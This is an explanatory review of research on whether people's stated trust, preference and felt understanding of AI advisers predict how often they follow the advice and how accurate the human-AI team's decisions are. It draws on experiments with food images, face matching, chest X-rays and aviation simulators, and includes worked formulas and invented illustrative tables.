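# Do Stated Trust and Preference Predict How Well People Decide with AI?

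## What is being predicted, and from what

In AI-assisted decision-making, a person sees an AI system's recommendation and then makes the final decision. Hospitals, schools and businesses now rely on many of these human-AI decision teams. To find out whether a team works, researchers often ask the person whether they trust the AI, prefer it to another one, and understand how it reached its answer. The person's answers can replace a test of the team only if they predict how accurate its decisions are.

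*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment in which people looked at photographs of plates of food and decided whether fat made up more than a given percentage of the nutrients on each plate. Beside each photograph, a simulated AI gave its own yes-or-no answer with an explanation, such as a list of the main ingredients it recognised. The AI answered correctly on 75% of the plates. Participants occasionally filled in a questionnaire between plates.

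### What the person reports

Stated trust is a person's answer to a question about how far they trust the AI. Participants in the food experiment read the sentence "I trust this AI to assess the fat content of food" and rated their agreement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). This rating records an attitude. Lee and See, two engineers whose review *Trust in automation* (2004) supplied the definition that much later work uses, describe trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. In their account, beliefs about the machine lead to attitudes, then intentions, then behaviour. Other factors can interrupt this sequence. For example, an operator may trust an automatic controller and still leave it off because there is no time to engage it. Many researchers use the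 word "trust" more loosely. According to *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* (2024), studies have measured it both by how much a person uses the aid and with ratings, and only the ratings are stated trust.

Stated preference is which system a person says they like better or would rather use, so it needs at least two systems to compare. In one experiment, Buçinca's team showed every participant two kinds of explanation, each from a different simulated AI, and then asked "which AI would you prefer to interact with more?" Revealed preference is what people use, accept or pay for, which may differ from what they say they prefer.

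Felt understanding is a person's rating of how well they understand the AI or its explanation. The food experiment measured it with the item "I understand how the AI made this recommendation." A more general version is the first item of the Explanation Satisfaction Scale, an eight-item questionnaire in *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018). Researchers still use the scale, and *Explaining AI Without Code* (2026) gave it to all its participants. Tested understanding is what a person can demonstrate, for example by predicting what the AI will do on a new plate. In the scale's last item, people rate whether the explanation lets them judge when to trust the tool and when not to, so they are estimating their own level of the skill that a test of their decisions would measure.

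The questionnaires do not fully separate these attitudes. *Features of Explainability* (2022) reproduces an eight-item trust scale whose final item, "I like using the system for decision making", is a statement of preference. Another item is a statement that the person can count on the app to be correct all the time. This is false for an AI that errs on a quarter of the plates, but agreeing with it still raises the person's trust score. *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation* (2026) adds that many scales mix trust as an attitude with trust as an intention to act. Researchers also use different scales. The survey *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022) lists a dozen studies that measured trust with questionnaires of their own design. Two papers that both report "trust" may therefore be reporting answers to quite different questions.

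### What the person does

Reliance is following the AI's recommendation, and researchers measure it from behaviour. Overreliance is following the AI when it is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting it when it is right. Appropriate reliance is following right advice and rejecting wrong advice. Team accuracy is the share of the team's final decisions that are correct.

For a yes-or-no question these quantities fit together exactly. Let *a* be the AI's accuracy, *u* the share of its right answers that the person rejects, and *o* the share of its wrong answers that the person follows. Then

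team accuracy = *a*(1 − *u*) + (1 − *a*)(1 − *o*).

Suppose the AI is right on 18 plates out of 24. One person follows 16 of the right answers and 4 of the 6 wrong ones. Another follows only 12 of the right answers but none of the wrong ones. Both finish with 18 correct decisions, or 75%, although the first relied on the AI 20 times and the second 12 times. A count of how often people follow the AI therefore cannot replace a count of how often they are right, and neither figure alone shows which kind of mistake they make. (With more than two possible answers, the formula overstates accuracy, since a person can reject a wrong answer and choose another wrong one.)

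Someone who appears to follow the AI's advice may have already agreed with it, as when they thought the plate was fatty before seeing the AI's "yes". To separate influence from agreement, many experiments use a two-step setup, in which the person decides alone, then sees the AI's advice and may revise. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance from behaviour and found that 20 used a procedure with two or more steps. The first answer, the advice and the final answer can each be right or wrong, so each decision falls into one of eight combinations.

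Researchers disagree about which of the eight to count. The older approach uses only the advice and the final answer, so a person who was right from the start, received right advice and kept their answer counts as relying appropriately. A newer approach, which Raees and Papangelis credit to Schemmer and colleagues, counts only cases in which either the person or the AI, but not both, started with the right answer. It measures how often people who started wrong switched to the AI's right answer, and how often people who started right kept their answer when the AI was wrong. The newer measures come closer to capturing how well people tell good advice from bad. Team accuracy still matters most to the people affected by the decision, and 16 of the 22 studies reported it.

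### Why researchers ask instead of testing

A rating takes seconds to collect and suits almost any system, whereas measuring team accuracy requires a correct answer for every case. Some products may not have one. Raees and Papangelis point out that the output of generative AI often has no fixed correct version to check against. Experiments with realistic tasks also take time and money, as Buçinca's team concede. *From Trust in Automation to Trust in AI in Healthcare*, a 2025 review, credits questionnaires with efficiency and broad coverage of what trust involves, but lists faulty recall and an imperfect match with what people do as weaknesses. Questionnaires remain the usual tool in research on trust in automation. Even among the 22 studies above, which Raees and Papangelis selected because they measured behaviour, 20 also collected ratings.

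Using a trust rating in place of a test assumes that stated trust predicts reliance and that reliance leads to correct decisions. The review *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence* (2024) sets out the usual reasoning that people who trust a system follow its recommendations more, supervise it less and hand more decisions over to it, and that joint performance may improve when the system is accurate. The second assumption depends on the AI being right, and asking people about their attitudes can't establish that. Using a preference rating assumes that people like what helps them, and using a rating of felt understanding assumes that people who feel they understand the AI can also tell when it is wrong.

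Buçinca's team studied the question because evidence was growing that people who make decisions with an AI often perform worse than the AI alone, and because they suspected that researchers had been judging designs by the wrong measures.

### The right amount of trust

Engineers who studied autopilots and plant controllers had already given up the idea that more trust is better. Lee and See advised designers to "design for appropriate trust not greater trust". Drawing on Muir's 1987 work among others, they call the match between a person's trust and a machine's real capabilities "calibration". Trust that exceeds those capabilities is overtrust. Their example is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew did not step in when the automated navigation system malfunctioned, and which drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Trust that falls short of the capabilities is distrust,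 as in some paper mills where operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit these could have brought. Parasuraman and Riley had named the corresponding behaviours in 1997, calling overreliance on automation "misuse" and neglect of it "disuse".

A trust score alone cannot show whether a person trusts the AI too much or too little, because a 4 on a five-point scale has no unit in common with an accuracy of 75%. Suppose two interfaces present the same AI, and average trust is 3 with the first and 4 with the second. The second may be an improvement if people trusted the AI too little with the first, but it has made matters worse if they already trusted it too much. Researchers need to know how good the AI is, and where it fails, to tell which is the case.

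Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, also hold that the goal is trust that is neither too high nor too low for the machine and the situation. They stress that researchers must infer trust because nobody can observe it directly. Researchers who use a questionnaire must therefore make two inferences, first from a person's answers to their attitude, and then from that attitude to whether it suits the machine.

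### Three meanings of "predict"

The claim that ratings predict accuracy can mean three different things, and evidence for one need not support the others.

Person-level prediction compares people to see whether those who give higher ratings decide better. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) made this kind of comparison for reliance rather than decision quality, examining whether participants with higher trust scores were more likely to follow the AI's advice. Person-level prediction would matter to an employer who wants to know which staff need help with a new tool.

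Design-level prediction compares systems to test whether designs with higher ratings produce better decisions. A hospital needs to know this when it chooses between two interfaces, and a developer who uses a satisfaction survey to decide which version to release assumes that they do.

The two can point in opposite directions. In the invented example below, three people each make 20 decisions with design A and 20 with design B, and rate their trust in each design from 1 to 5.

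| Person | Trust in A | Correct with A | Trust in B | Correct with B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2 | 14 | 3 | 12 |
| Ben | 3 | 16 | 4 | 14 |
| Chloe | 4 | 18 | 5 | 16 |
| Average | 3 | 16 (80%) | 4 | 14 (70%) |

With either design, the more trusting person decides better, so Chloe does better than Ben and Ben does better than Ana. Yet all three trust B more than A and decide worse with B. A buyer who went by the trust ratings would choose B and lose ten percentage points of accuracy. Both patterns can have ordinary causes. Chloe may know more about food than Ana, which helps her spot more errors and makes her more at ease with the tool, while B may word its advice so confidently that everyone checks it less.

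Pooling the data hides the problem. Across all six pairs of trust score and correct decisions, the correlation is about 0.45, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. That looks like moderate support for the questionnaire, but it would mislead anyone who used it to choose between A and B. To test design-level prediction, researchers have to compare the designs' average ratings with the accuracy each design produces, and two designs give only one comparison.

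Prediction can also be tested from case to case within one person, by checking whether Ben's trust is higher on the plates where the AI is right than on those where it is wrong. Lee and See say that trust has high temporal specificity when it follows moment-to-moment changes in a machine's capability. They separate this from calibration, and the food task shows why. Suppose someone correctly believes that the AI is right three times in four, and trusts it to exactly that degree on every plate. Their trust is perfectly calibrated on average, but it doesn't help them pick out the six plates on which the AI errs. If they follow the AI every time, they will be right on 75% of the plates and will accept all of its mistakes.

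The timing of the questions limits which predictions researchers can examine. In the food experiment, the participants who saw both kinds of explanation rated their understanding after every plate and their trust after every four, and said which of the two AIs they preferred once, at the end. Researchers can use the understanding ratings to check whether people felt less sure on the plates where the AI was wrong. Each trust rating covers four plates, so it doesn't separate right advice from wrong advice within that group, and the final preference can only be used to compare the two designs. Kohn and colleagues similarly criticize much of the field because trust changes during use, and a scale that participants fill in only occasionally can miss those changes.

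## Whether stated trust predicts reliance

People who say they trust an automated aid more tend to follow it more, but the tendency is weak. It is clearest when researchers change how accurate the aid is. Changing only how the aid presents its advice, or who is said to have given it, often changes trust ratings without changing behaviour. Whether people are right to follow the aid depends on how good it is.

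### Why people act against their stated trust

A person who is short of time may follow advice they don't much trust, because checking it would take more attention than they can spare. Patton's (2023) psychology dissertation, *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, cites four studies in which people relied more on automation as their work became harder, and two that suggest the opposite. Patton argues that a very difficult task almost forces the operator to use the aid, whatever they think of it. Reliance can then rise while trust stays the same.

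Self-confidence matters because people are choosing between the AI's judgement and their own. Someone who trusts the AI but trusts themselves more will tend to overrule it, and someone with little faith in either may still defer to it. In Patton's simulated warehouse, people used the automation more when they trusted it highly and had little confidence in themselves. In a later experiment on identifying hostile ships, use also varied with how heavy participants felt their workload was. Self-confidence is also a poor guide to ability. Patton cites evidence that people overrate themselves, especially on difficult tasks, and a 1995 experiment by Riley that found no correlation between people's accuracy without the automation and how much they used it.

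Convenience can also lead people to rely on sources they say they don't trust. In interviews reported in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students said they had little trust in AI systems, citing made-up facts, shallow reasoning and weak mathematics, but relied on them heavily. They trusted human experts but relied on them little. The paper suggests that students' trust depended on how much they thought the source knew, while their reliance depended on social factors, such as the barriers to approaching an expert.

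Trust questionnaires may also predict reliance poorly because they usually ask about a system as a whole, whereas reliance is a series of separate acts. A participant in the food experiment could trust the AI in general and still reject its answer about one plate because they could see the butter. The broadest questionnaires ask about a person's general readiness to trust, and according to *Adjust for Trust* (2025), earlier studies found that this trait did not predict reliance. The paper proposes a much narrower link, between the trust a person reports after one decision and whether they switch to the AI's answer on the next.

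### The link across people

In *The relationship of trust and dependence*, Patton and Wickens (2024) reviewed experiments that measured both trust and dependence. They use "dependence" slightly more broadly than reliance, to mean acting on an aid's recommendation or switching the aid on. The average correlation between the two across people was "quite low", so people who trust automation more do not necessarily depend on it more.

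For an earlier version of the review, in her dissertation, Patton searched for peer-reviewed papers that had measured trust with a questionnaire and dependence from behaviour, and counted 14 articles on the general relationship. Her table lists 25 usable correlations from 10 papers, published between 1992 and 2022. They range from −.23 to .71, and she gives their weighted average as .15, so differences in trust account for about 2% of the variation in dependence. (Her discussion puts the average at .13. The table yields about .15 if every correlation counts equally and .165 if larger samples count for more, so the discrepancy matters little.) With a correlation of .15, the more trusting of two randomly chosen people is also the more reliant about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

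The .71 is weak evidence because it comes from an experiment by Muir and Moray with six participants, a sample compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −.24 to .97. The average is probably a little too high, because one paper reported a significant correlation for one kind of dependence but left out the figure for another that was not significant. Most of these experiments also studied alarms, process controllers and similar automation rather than AI systems that give a recommendation on each case.

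*Not All Trust is the Same* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2026) tested the relationship between stated trust and reliance using AI advice of that kind. Participants were asked to imagine working in a university's student support office, and 298 completed the study. Each looked at the records of 15 students, including grades, exams passed, family background and tuition debt, and decided whether each student was on track to graduate or likely to drop out. A simulated AI gave a prediction for every student and was correct for 11 of the 15, or 73%. In an earlier trial, people working without the AI were correct 70% of the time, so neither accepting every prediction nor ignoring the AI was clearly the better strategy. Participants did not learn during the task whether their decisions were correct. At the end, they completed a shortened version of an established trust questionnaire, answering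 on a scale from 1 to 5.

Average trust was 3.22, and people accepted 73% of the AI's predictions. The correlation between the two was .25, with a 95% confidence interval from .14 to .35. About half the participants used a two-step setup, which let Spillner and colleagues count how often people changed their minds when the AI disagreed with their first answer. This separates the AI's influence from prior agreement. These participants switched 35% of the time, and their switch rate also had a correlation of .25 with trust. Participants who felt they knew the subject reported more trust in the AI but relied on it no more than the others.

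The two-step setup increased overreliance, multiplying the odds that a person would accept a wrong prediction by about 1.6. This was surprising because the setup is a form of cognitive forcing, which Buçinca and colleagues had found in 2021 to reduce overreliance. Spillner and colleagues suggest that people who had already put effort into a first answer may have been more open to the AI's suggestion afterwards. The result rests on only four wrong predictions, so another set of students might have given a different one. Even so, it shows that a questionnaire can miss a change in reliance. The setup had no overall effect on stated trust. Trust was higher with two steps than with one if the AI explained itself (3.34 against 3.09) and about the same if it did not (3.20 against 3.25), whereas overreliance rose in both cases.

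Correlations of this size also appear outside studies of simulated advisers. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), participants decided whether to approve an expert, talked to a conversational AI, and then decided again. Trust in the AI's competence modestly predicted reliance on it (standardised coefficient .21, p = .04), and general knowledge of AI predicted reliance about as well (.18).

*The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025), a US Army laboratory study, found no link between stated trust and reliance. Seventeen military aviators, who averaged almost 2,200 flight hours, each completed four five-minute trials on a simulator. They had to watch system gauges, handle radio calls, track a target and manage resources at the same time, and could hand any of these jobs to automation that was 70% reliable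 in half of the trials and 90% reliable in the others. They answered six questions about their general readiness to trust automation before the trials and a 12-item trust checklist after each one. Those with more general trust also scored higher on the checklist, but neither score predicted how long they left the automation on, whether they switched it on unprompted, or whether they did so when a prompt told them to.

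The task and the workload predicted behaviour much better than stated trust did. Aviators handed over resource management unprompted in 59 of 68 trials and system monitoring in only 24. They were also more likely to obey a prompt when they felt more heavily loaded. But with only 17 people, a simple correlation has to reach about .48 to be significant. If the true correlation were .25, as in the student task, researchers would detect it only about one time in six. The Army result is therefore hard to tell apart from the weak positive link in the larger studies, although it makes a strong link unlikely in that setting.

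### When the system changes

When automation becomes more accurate, trust and reliance move in the same direction. Patton found six articles that varied the automation's accuracy, and in them trust and dependence rose and fell together. She could not say by how much because most of the articles did not report the necessary figures. In the published review, Patton and Wickens estimate that greater accuracy raised trust ratings "twice as fast as dependence behaviours". In *Weather Forecasting Automation Error Type, Reliability, and Transparency Affect Use*, Short (2026) attributes this estimate to three experiments published between 2008 and 2020. Three experiments are few for estimating a ratio, but trust and dependence also moved in the same direction in Short's own two experiments. In these, 208 and 163 people used automated snowfall forecasts to decide whether to close a school, and both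 trust and dependence were higher when the forecasts were 90% reliable than when they were 70% reliable. The Army aviators are an exception because they used the automation about equally at those two levels.

Trust also seems to fall more than reliance when an AI makes mistakes. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* (Fike, Wang and Bashir, 2026) reviewed six studies, only one of which deliberately exposed people to AI errors and then measured what they did. In that experiment, by Klingbeil and colleagues, trust ratings fell somewhat and reliance fell less, so people kept accepting bad advice from an AI they now rated lower. A developer who sees trust scores drop after a faulty update therefore can't assume that users have started checking the AI's output.

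Changes to presentation can affect ratings without any visible effect on behaviour. *The Devil You Don't Know* (Hood, 2023), a National Intelligence University monograph, reports two experiments in which people worked with a simulated AI whose recommendations were right on average but varied randomly. In one, imagery analysts counted four-door cars in satellite pictures. Some saw only the AI's count. Others saw the results of six statistical models and had to work out which fitted best, a format Hood calls more explainable. Afterwards, everyone rated how much they had relied on the AI, and Hood compared these ratings with how close their counts were to its recommendations.

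Analysts who saw the bare number reported relying on the AI more (an average rating of 3.72 against 3.35), though the difference fell just short of significance (p = .06). Their actual reliance did not differ significantly. A second experiment, in which analysts and editors counted mistakes in a text, found a clear difference in reported reliance (p = .001) but again no significant difference in actual reliance (p = .78). The monograph's opening summary wrongly states that people reported more reliance on the more explainable advice; its results section and statistics agree that they reported less. Dropout is also a reason for caution, since only 47 of the 75 imagery analysts finished, and in the second experiment fewer than half of those who had no choice of format finished.

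Trust may fail to predict reliance because it is an attitude, but here people were asked about the behaviour itself and still misjudged how much they had relied on the AI minutes earlier. Hood also reports a separate experiment in which 157 online participants decided which films to produce with an AI's advice. Those who reported relying on it more had in fact accepted more of its recommendations. So self-reports predicted which people relied more on the AI in one task, but failed to predict which designs led to more reliance in another.

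Physicians show a similar split between what they think of advice and what they do with it. In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) gave 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine eight chest X-rays, each with a suggested diagnosis. Six of the suggestions were accurate and two were inaccurate. Human experts had written all of them, but half the participants believed theirs came from an AI and the other half believed theirs came from an experienced radiologist. Radiologists rated the advice lower in quality when it carried the AI label, while the other physicians' ratings did not differ significantly.

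The label made no significant difference to how often either group reached the right diagnosis, but the quality of the advice made a large difference. Radiologists did 40% better with accurate advice than with inaccurate advice, and the other physicians did 38% better. When the advice was inaccurate, 28% of the radiologists and 42% of the other physicians got both patients wrong. Some of them might have missed those diagnoses without any advice, and there was no unaided group to compare them with. But the same X-ray came with accurate advice for some participants and inaccurate advice for others, so the overall gap shows that the advice swayed them.

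Both groups rated inaccurate advice lower than accurate advice, the radiologists by a much wider margin. They had some sense of which suggestions were bad, yet many still got the diagnosis wrong. Gaube and colleagues offer possible explanations for why the AI label affected the radiologists' ratings but not their diagnoses. The difference in ratings may have been too small to affect a diagnosis, or the radiologists may have given the answer they thought their profession expected. Physicians do not always dislike AI advice. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, which used similar labels but only correct advice, physicians rated the AI's advice higher than the human's.

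### How much of the gap is measurement error

Some of the weakness in these correlations comes from the measurements. A person may answer the same questionnaire a little differently on two days, and may accept the AI's advice on 12 cases out of 15 in one session and 10 in the next, without any change in attitude or habit. Psychologists call the share of variation in a measure that is not chance of this kind its reliability. (The word is the same as for the reliability of automation, but the two have nothing to do with each other.) Chance variation spreads both sets of scores out without making them move together, so it weakens the correlation:

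observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other).

Suppose the true correlation between trust and reliance is 0.5, the trust rating has a reliability of 0.6 and the behavioural measure has a reliability of 0.5. Researchers would then observe a correlation of only about 0.27, which is 0.5 multiplied by the square root of 0.6 × 0.5. This formula assumes that the errors in the two measures are unrelated. It can also be used in reverse to estimate what true correlations could lie behind the figures from Patton's dissertation (.15) and from Spillner and colleagues (.25).

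| Reliability of the trust measure | Reliability of the reliance measure | True correlation if .15 is observed | True correlation if .25 is observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | .17 | .28 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | .22 | .37 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | .27 | .46 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | .35 | .59 |

The number of questions affects the first column. If a single question such as "Do you trust this AI?" has a reliability of 0.4, then by the Spearman–Brown formula a scale of 12 equally good questions would reach 0.89. The longer scale would raise the observed correlation by about half, for example from .15 to .22. But single questions can't be the main reason for the gap, because Spillner and colleagues used several sections of an established questionnaire and still found a correlation of .25, and the Army's 12-item checklist predicted nothing. A longer scale may also mix questions about different things. In *Multilevel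 confirmatory factor analysis reveals two distinct human–automation trust constructs*, Yamani, Long and colleagues (2024) examined existing trust scales with a statistical method that groups questions by what they have in common, and concluded that the scales measure two different kinds of trust.

Behaviour is probably measured with more noise than stated trust. If every participant in the student task had the same 73% tendency to accept the AI's predictions, chance alone would give their acceptance rates over 15 students a standard deviation of about .114. The actual standard deviation was .125, so by this rough estimate only about a sixth of the variation in acceptance reflects real differences between people. That estimate is too low, because chance produces less spread when some students are easier to judge than others. A reliability between 0.2 and 0.4 seems more plausible. If the trust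 questionnaire had a reliability of 0.9, the true correlation between trust and acceptance would then be between about .4 and .6.

So the common conclusion that trust and reliance are only weakly related may be truer of short experiments than of people's reliance over the long run. Over a year of decisions, chance variation in a person's reliance would largely average out, and a trust questionnaire might then identify the employees who rely more on AI noticeably better than a correlation of .25 implies. But even a true correlation of .6 would leave almost two-thirds of the variation in reliance unexplained. The direction of influence is also uncertain. Participants in the student task rated their trust after making all their decisions, so some may have concluded that they trusted the AI because they had kept agreeing with it. According to Patton, Sheridan suggested in 1989 that depending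 on automation leads people to trust it.

Comparisons between designs use group averages, which random error in individual answers does not push up or down. Such error is therefore a poor explanation for the radiologists' lower ratings of AI-labelled advice or for the difference in reported reliance between Hood's two formats. It could hide a small difference in behaviour, so "no significant difference" in these studies does not prove there was none. It could also partly explain the finding that trust rises twice as fast as dependence. A rating and a rate of use have no common unit, so such comparisons normally divide each change by the spread of the scores. Noise widens that spread, so if behaviour is the noisier measure, its change will look smaller than it is.

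### "Guides, but does not determine"

Researchers who study trust can explain these low correlations. Lee and See wrote in 2004, before most of the experiments, that trust "guides, but does not determine, reliance". If workload, self-confidence and the effort of checking also influence behaviour, we should expect a modest correlation, and it is no reason to stop studying trust. Patton cites three experiments in which trust helped to explain why people depend more on more accurate automation.

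She also thinks trust may show in behavior other than accepting advice. An operator who has to use a system they distrust may keep looking at it and neglect their other work. In the eye-tracking results she collected, people who trusted the automation more looked at it less, with an average correlation of −.31. This is stronger than the link between trust and dependence, but it comes from three correlations in two papers, one of them based on six people.

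The reply that trust "guides" reliance is too easy to satisfy, since almost any correlation above zero is compatible with it. To test it, somebody has to say in advance when trust should matter more. Chancey and Handley, in *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm*, propose that an aid's performance can affect dependence through trust only if the person faces an obvious choice and runs some risk by depending on the aid. Hoff and Bashir, whose 2015 review Patton draws on, expect a weaker link between trust and reliance when people have little freedom to decide or cannot judge how much the automation is helping them. Short cites evidence from Ku and colleagues (2025) that trust predicts dependence better when workload is low. These conditions are consistent with the idea that trust can affect a decision more when the person has time to consider it, is free to act on it and has something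 to lose.

Few of the experiments provide all of this. The aviators were free to choose but very busy, and the participants in the student task had time but, as Spillner and colleagues acknowledge, only imaginary stakes. The link between stated trust and reliance could be stronger in unhurried work with real consequences than in the laboratory. But risk may strengthen it less than the theory suggests. A study by Fahnenstich and colleagues, reviewed by Fike and colleagues, compared advice from an AI and a person. When the stakes in the scenario were higher, people's stated trust in the AI fell relative to their trust in the human adviser, but their reliance shifted less.

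## When more trust raises accuracy and when it lowers it

People who trust an AI more follow it only slightly more often. Whether the extra reliance helps them depends on how accurate the AI is compared with them and whether they can tell when it is wrong.

### Following the AI at a fixed rate

Suppose someone follows the AI on a share *t* of the cases, regardless of whether it is right, and decides alone on the rest. Let *a* be the AI's accuracy, as before, and *h* the person's accuracy without it. Then

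team accuracy = *t* × *a* + (1 − *t*) × *h* = *h* + *t* × (*a* − *h*).

If trust increases *t*, the share of cases in which a person relies on the AI, accuracy rises exactly when the AI is more accurate than the person. For example, a person who gets 65% of cases right alone might go from relying on the AI in 40% of cases to relying on it in 60%. If the AI is right 75% of the time, team accuracy rises from 69% to 71%. If the AI is right 55% of the time, team accuracy falls from 61% to 59%.

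Accuracy changes little despite the large increase in reliance, because the person's accuracy and the AI's are only ten percentage points apart. A typical difference in stated trust would change accuracy even less. If one more point of trust led people to follow the AI on 5 more cases in 100, accuracy with the better AI would rise by half a percentage point. Researchers would need roughly 130,000 decisions from each of two groups to detect that reliably. An experiment with a few hundred people can therefore find no effect of trust on accuracy even if the formula is right.

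The formula assumes that the person cannot tell when the AI is right. It also assumes that they are as accurate on the remaining cases as they would be without the AI, although seeing its answer might distract them or prompt them to look again. Because *h* differs between people, the same AI can be more accurate than a beginner and less accurate than an expert.

Under these assumptions, the team's accuracy always lies between the person's and the AI's. The best policy is then to always follow the AI or never follow it, and there is no point in having a team. A team can be more accurate than both of its members only if the person follows the AI selectively.

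### Telling good advice from bad

The two-step setup shows how selectively people rely on the AI, because their first answer records what they would have decided alone. When the person and the AI disagree on a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is right. Let *p* be the share of all cases in which only the AI is right, and *q* the share in which only the person is right. Schemmer and colleagues define a rate for each kind of disagreement. Relative AI reliance is how often the person switches when only the AI is right, and relative self-reliance is how often they keep their answer when only they are right.

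If people always keep an answer that the AI agrees with, then

team accuracy = *h* + *p* × (relative AI reliance) − *q* × (1 − relative self-reliance).

The *p* term is the errors the person corrects by listening to the AI, and the *q* term is the right answers they give up. When the person switches equally often in both situations, the formula reduces to the simpler one, because *a* − *h* equals *p* − *q*.

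A person who is generally more willing to accept advice switches to the AI's answer more often, whether the AI is right or wrong. This raises their relative AI reliance and lowers their relative self-reliance. The difference between the two switching rates shows how well they tell good advice from bad. The table below gives invented examples for a person who is right 65% of the time alone and whose errors are unrelated to the AI's.

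| Switches when only the AI is right | Switches when only the person is right | Accuracy with a 75% AI | Accuracy with a 55% AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40% | 69.0% | 61.0% |
| 60% | 60% | 71.0% | 59.0% |
| 60% | 20% | 77.5% | 70.7% |
| 80% | 40% | 79.5% | 68.7% |

A person who switches 60% of the time when the AI is right and 20% of the time when it is wrong is more accurate than either would be alone, even when the AI is less accurate than the person. Raising both switching rates by 20 points increases the person's accuracy with the 75% accurate AI and lowers it with the 55% accurate one, as in the simple case.

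But trust may also make people check less, which can lower accuracy even with the better AI. Suppose the same person went from switching to the AI's answer 60% of the time when it was right and 20% when it was wrong to switching 70% and 60% of the time. Their accuracy with the 75% AI would fall from 77.5% to 73.6%. To predict the effect of extra trust, researchers therefore need to know how it changes both switching rates and how accurate the AI and the person are.

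### When the AI is much better than the person

Carragher, Sturman and Hancock (2024), in *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, studied a task on which trust ought to help. They asked 160 people in the United States whether pairs of photographs showed the same person. Participants judged 40 pairs alone and then 40 with advice from a simulated face-recognition system. They were told, correctly, that the system was right 95% of the time. Between the two parts, they rated their trust in the system and their confidence in their own ability from 0 to 10. Relative trust is the trust rating minus the confidence rating.

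Average accuracy at matching faces rose from 82.2% alone to 91.3% with the system, which was better than nearly all the participants. People with higher relative trust gained more, with a correlation of .32 between relative trust and the share of the possible improvement they achieved. The trust rating by itself had a correlation of only .18. More confident participants improved less (a correlation of −.17), although they were apparently no better at the task, since self-confidence had no significant correlation with unaided accuracy.

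Other favourable opinions also predicted improvement. Among participants who thought the system was better at the task than they were, the median improvement was 60% of what was possible, compared with 22% among those who thought they were better. Among those who would rather have the system's help than another person's, it was 58%, compared with 40%. Participants gave all these answers before using the system on the test, so a good experience with it there can't explain them.

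Participants who said they trusted the system still did worse when it was wrong. It was wrong on two of the 40 pairs, and they got an average of 1.06 of those right, compared with 1.33 for participants who said they did not trust it. Without the system's advice, both groups had got about 1.55 out of 2 right on pairs of this kind. The difference of 0.27 pairs equals about 0.7 percentage points of accuracy over the 40. The trusting group more than made up for this on the other 38, and their median improvement was 10 points, compared with 6.25 for the others. Carragher and colleagues call the finding about errors preliminary because it rests on two pairs per person and only 30 people said they did not trust the system.

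The average participant gained 9.1 of the 12.8 points that separated them from the system. By the simple formula, someone would gain as much by following the system on about 71% of cases, chosen at random. Anyone who accepted all its decisions would have scored 95%, better than the average participant. Carragher and colleagues therefore warn against judging such a team by how much the person improves, since there is no reason to have people on the team if they improve by agreeing with everything. They think the team should be more accurate than the person or the system alone. With the system's help, 37 of the 160 participants scored above its 95%, including 15 who made no mistakes. People who reached at least 95% with the system had also been more accurate without it than the other participants (85.7% against 79.2%), which suggests that skill at the task helped them to reject its errors.

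These results compare people who already differed in trust. Changing what people believe about the AI may not have the same effect. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, gave 94 people recruited at German universities predictions from a real face-matching model that was right about 93% of the time. For some pairs of faces they said the model was 95% accurate, for others 70%, and for others they gave no figure. People improved more with no figure than with either figure, which suggests that believing an AI is accurate is not enough to make people use it well.

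### When some people are better than the AI

In *Advancing Human-AI Complementarity* (2022), Inkpen, Chappidi and colleagues studied people whose skill ranged from well below the AI's to well above it. Their 58 participants already played Stall Catchers, an online game in which volunteers help Alzheimer's research by watching clips of blood vessels in mouse brains and deciding whether the blood is flowing or stalled. After practice, each judged 40 clips alone and, later, 40 with advice from a simulated AI that was right 75% of the time. Average accuracy was 66% alone and 73% with the AI, but the gains depended heavily on skill. (The last two columns are calculated from the paper's figures, and they include advice that people would have agreed with anyway.)

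| Group | People | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with the AI | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low performers | 16 | 51% | 67% | 77% | 64% |
| Middle performers | 33 | 68% | 74% | 77% | 40% |
| High performers | 9 | 88% | 88% | 91% | 20% |

The low performers had the most to gain, and 15 of the 16 improved, but they accepted nearly two-thirds of the AI's mistakes and remained less accurate than the AI. The high performers' accuracy would have fallen to about 85% if they had followed the AI on a random fifth of the clips. It stayed at 88%, so they either largely ignored the AI or chose well when to follow it. Among the middle performers, 20 improved and 11 got worse. Six of the middle performers said they had ignored the AI, and four of those six got worse.

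Forty-seven players also rated the AI's performance and their own on a five-point scale. Among those whose accuracy changed, 16 of the 17 who rated the AI above themselves had improved, compared with three of the eight who rated it below themselves. This fits the result from face matching, but the evidence is weaker. The players gave these ratings after the test, and most of those who improved had done badly without the AI. They had good reason to rate the AI above themselves, so skill may explain both the rating and the improvement. Luck probably explains some of the improvement too. With 40 clips, chance typically shifts a person's score by about seven percentage points, so some people who scored low on their own would have done better the second time even without an AI.

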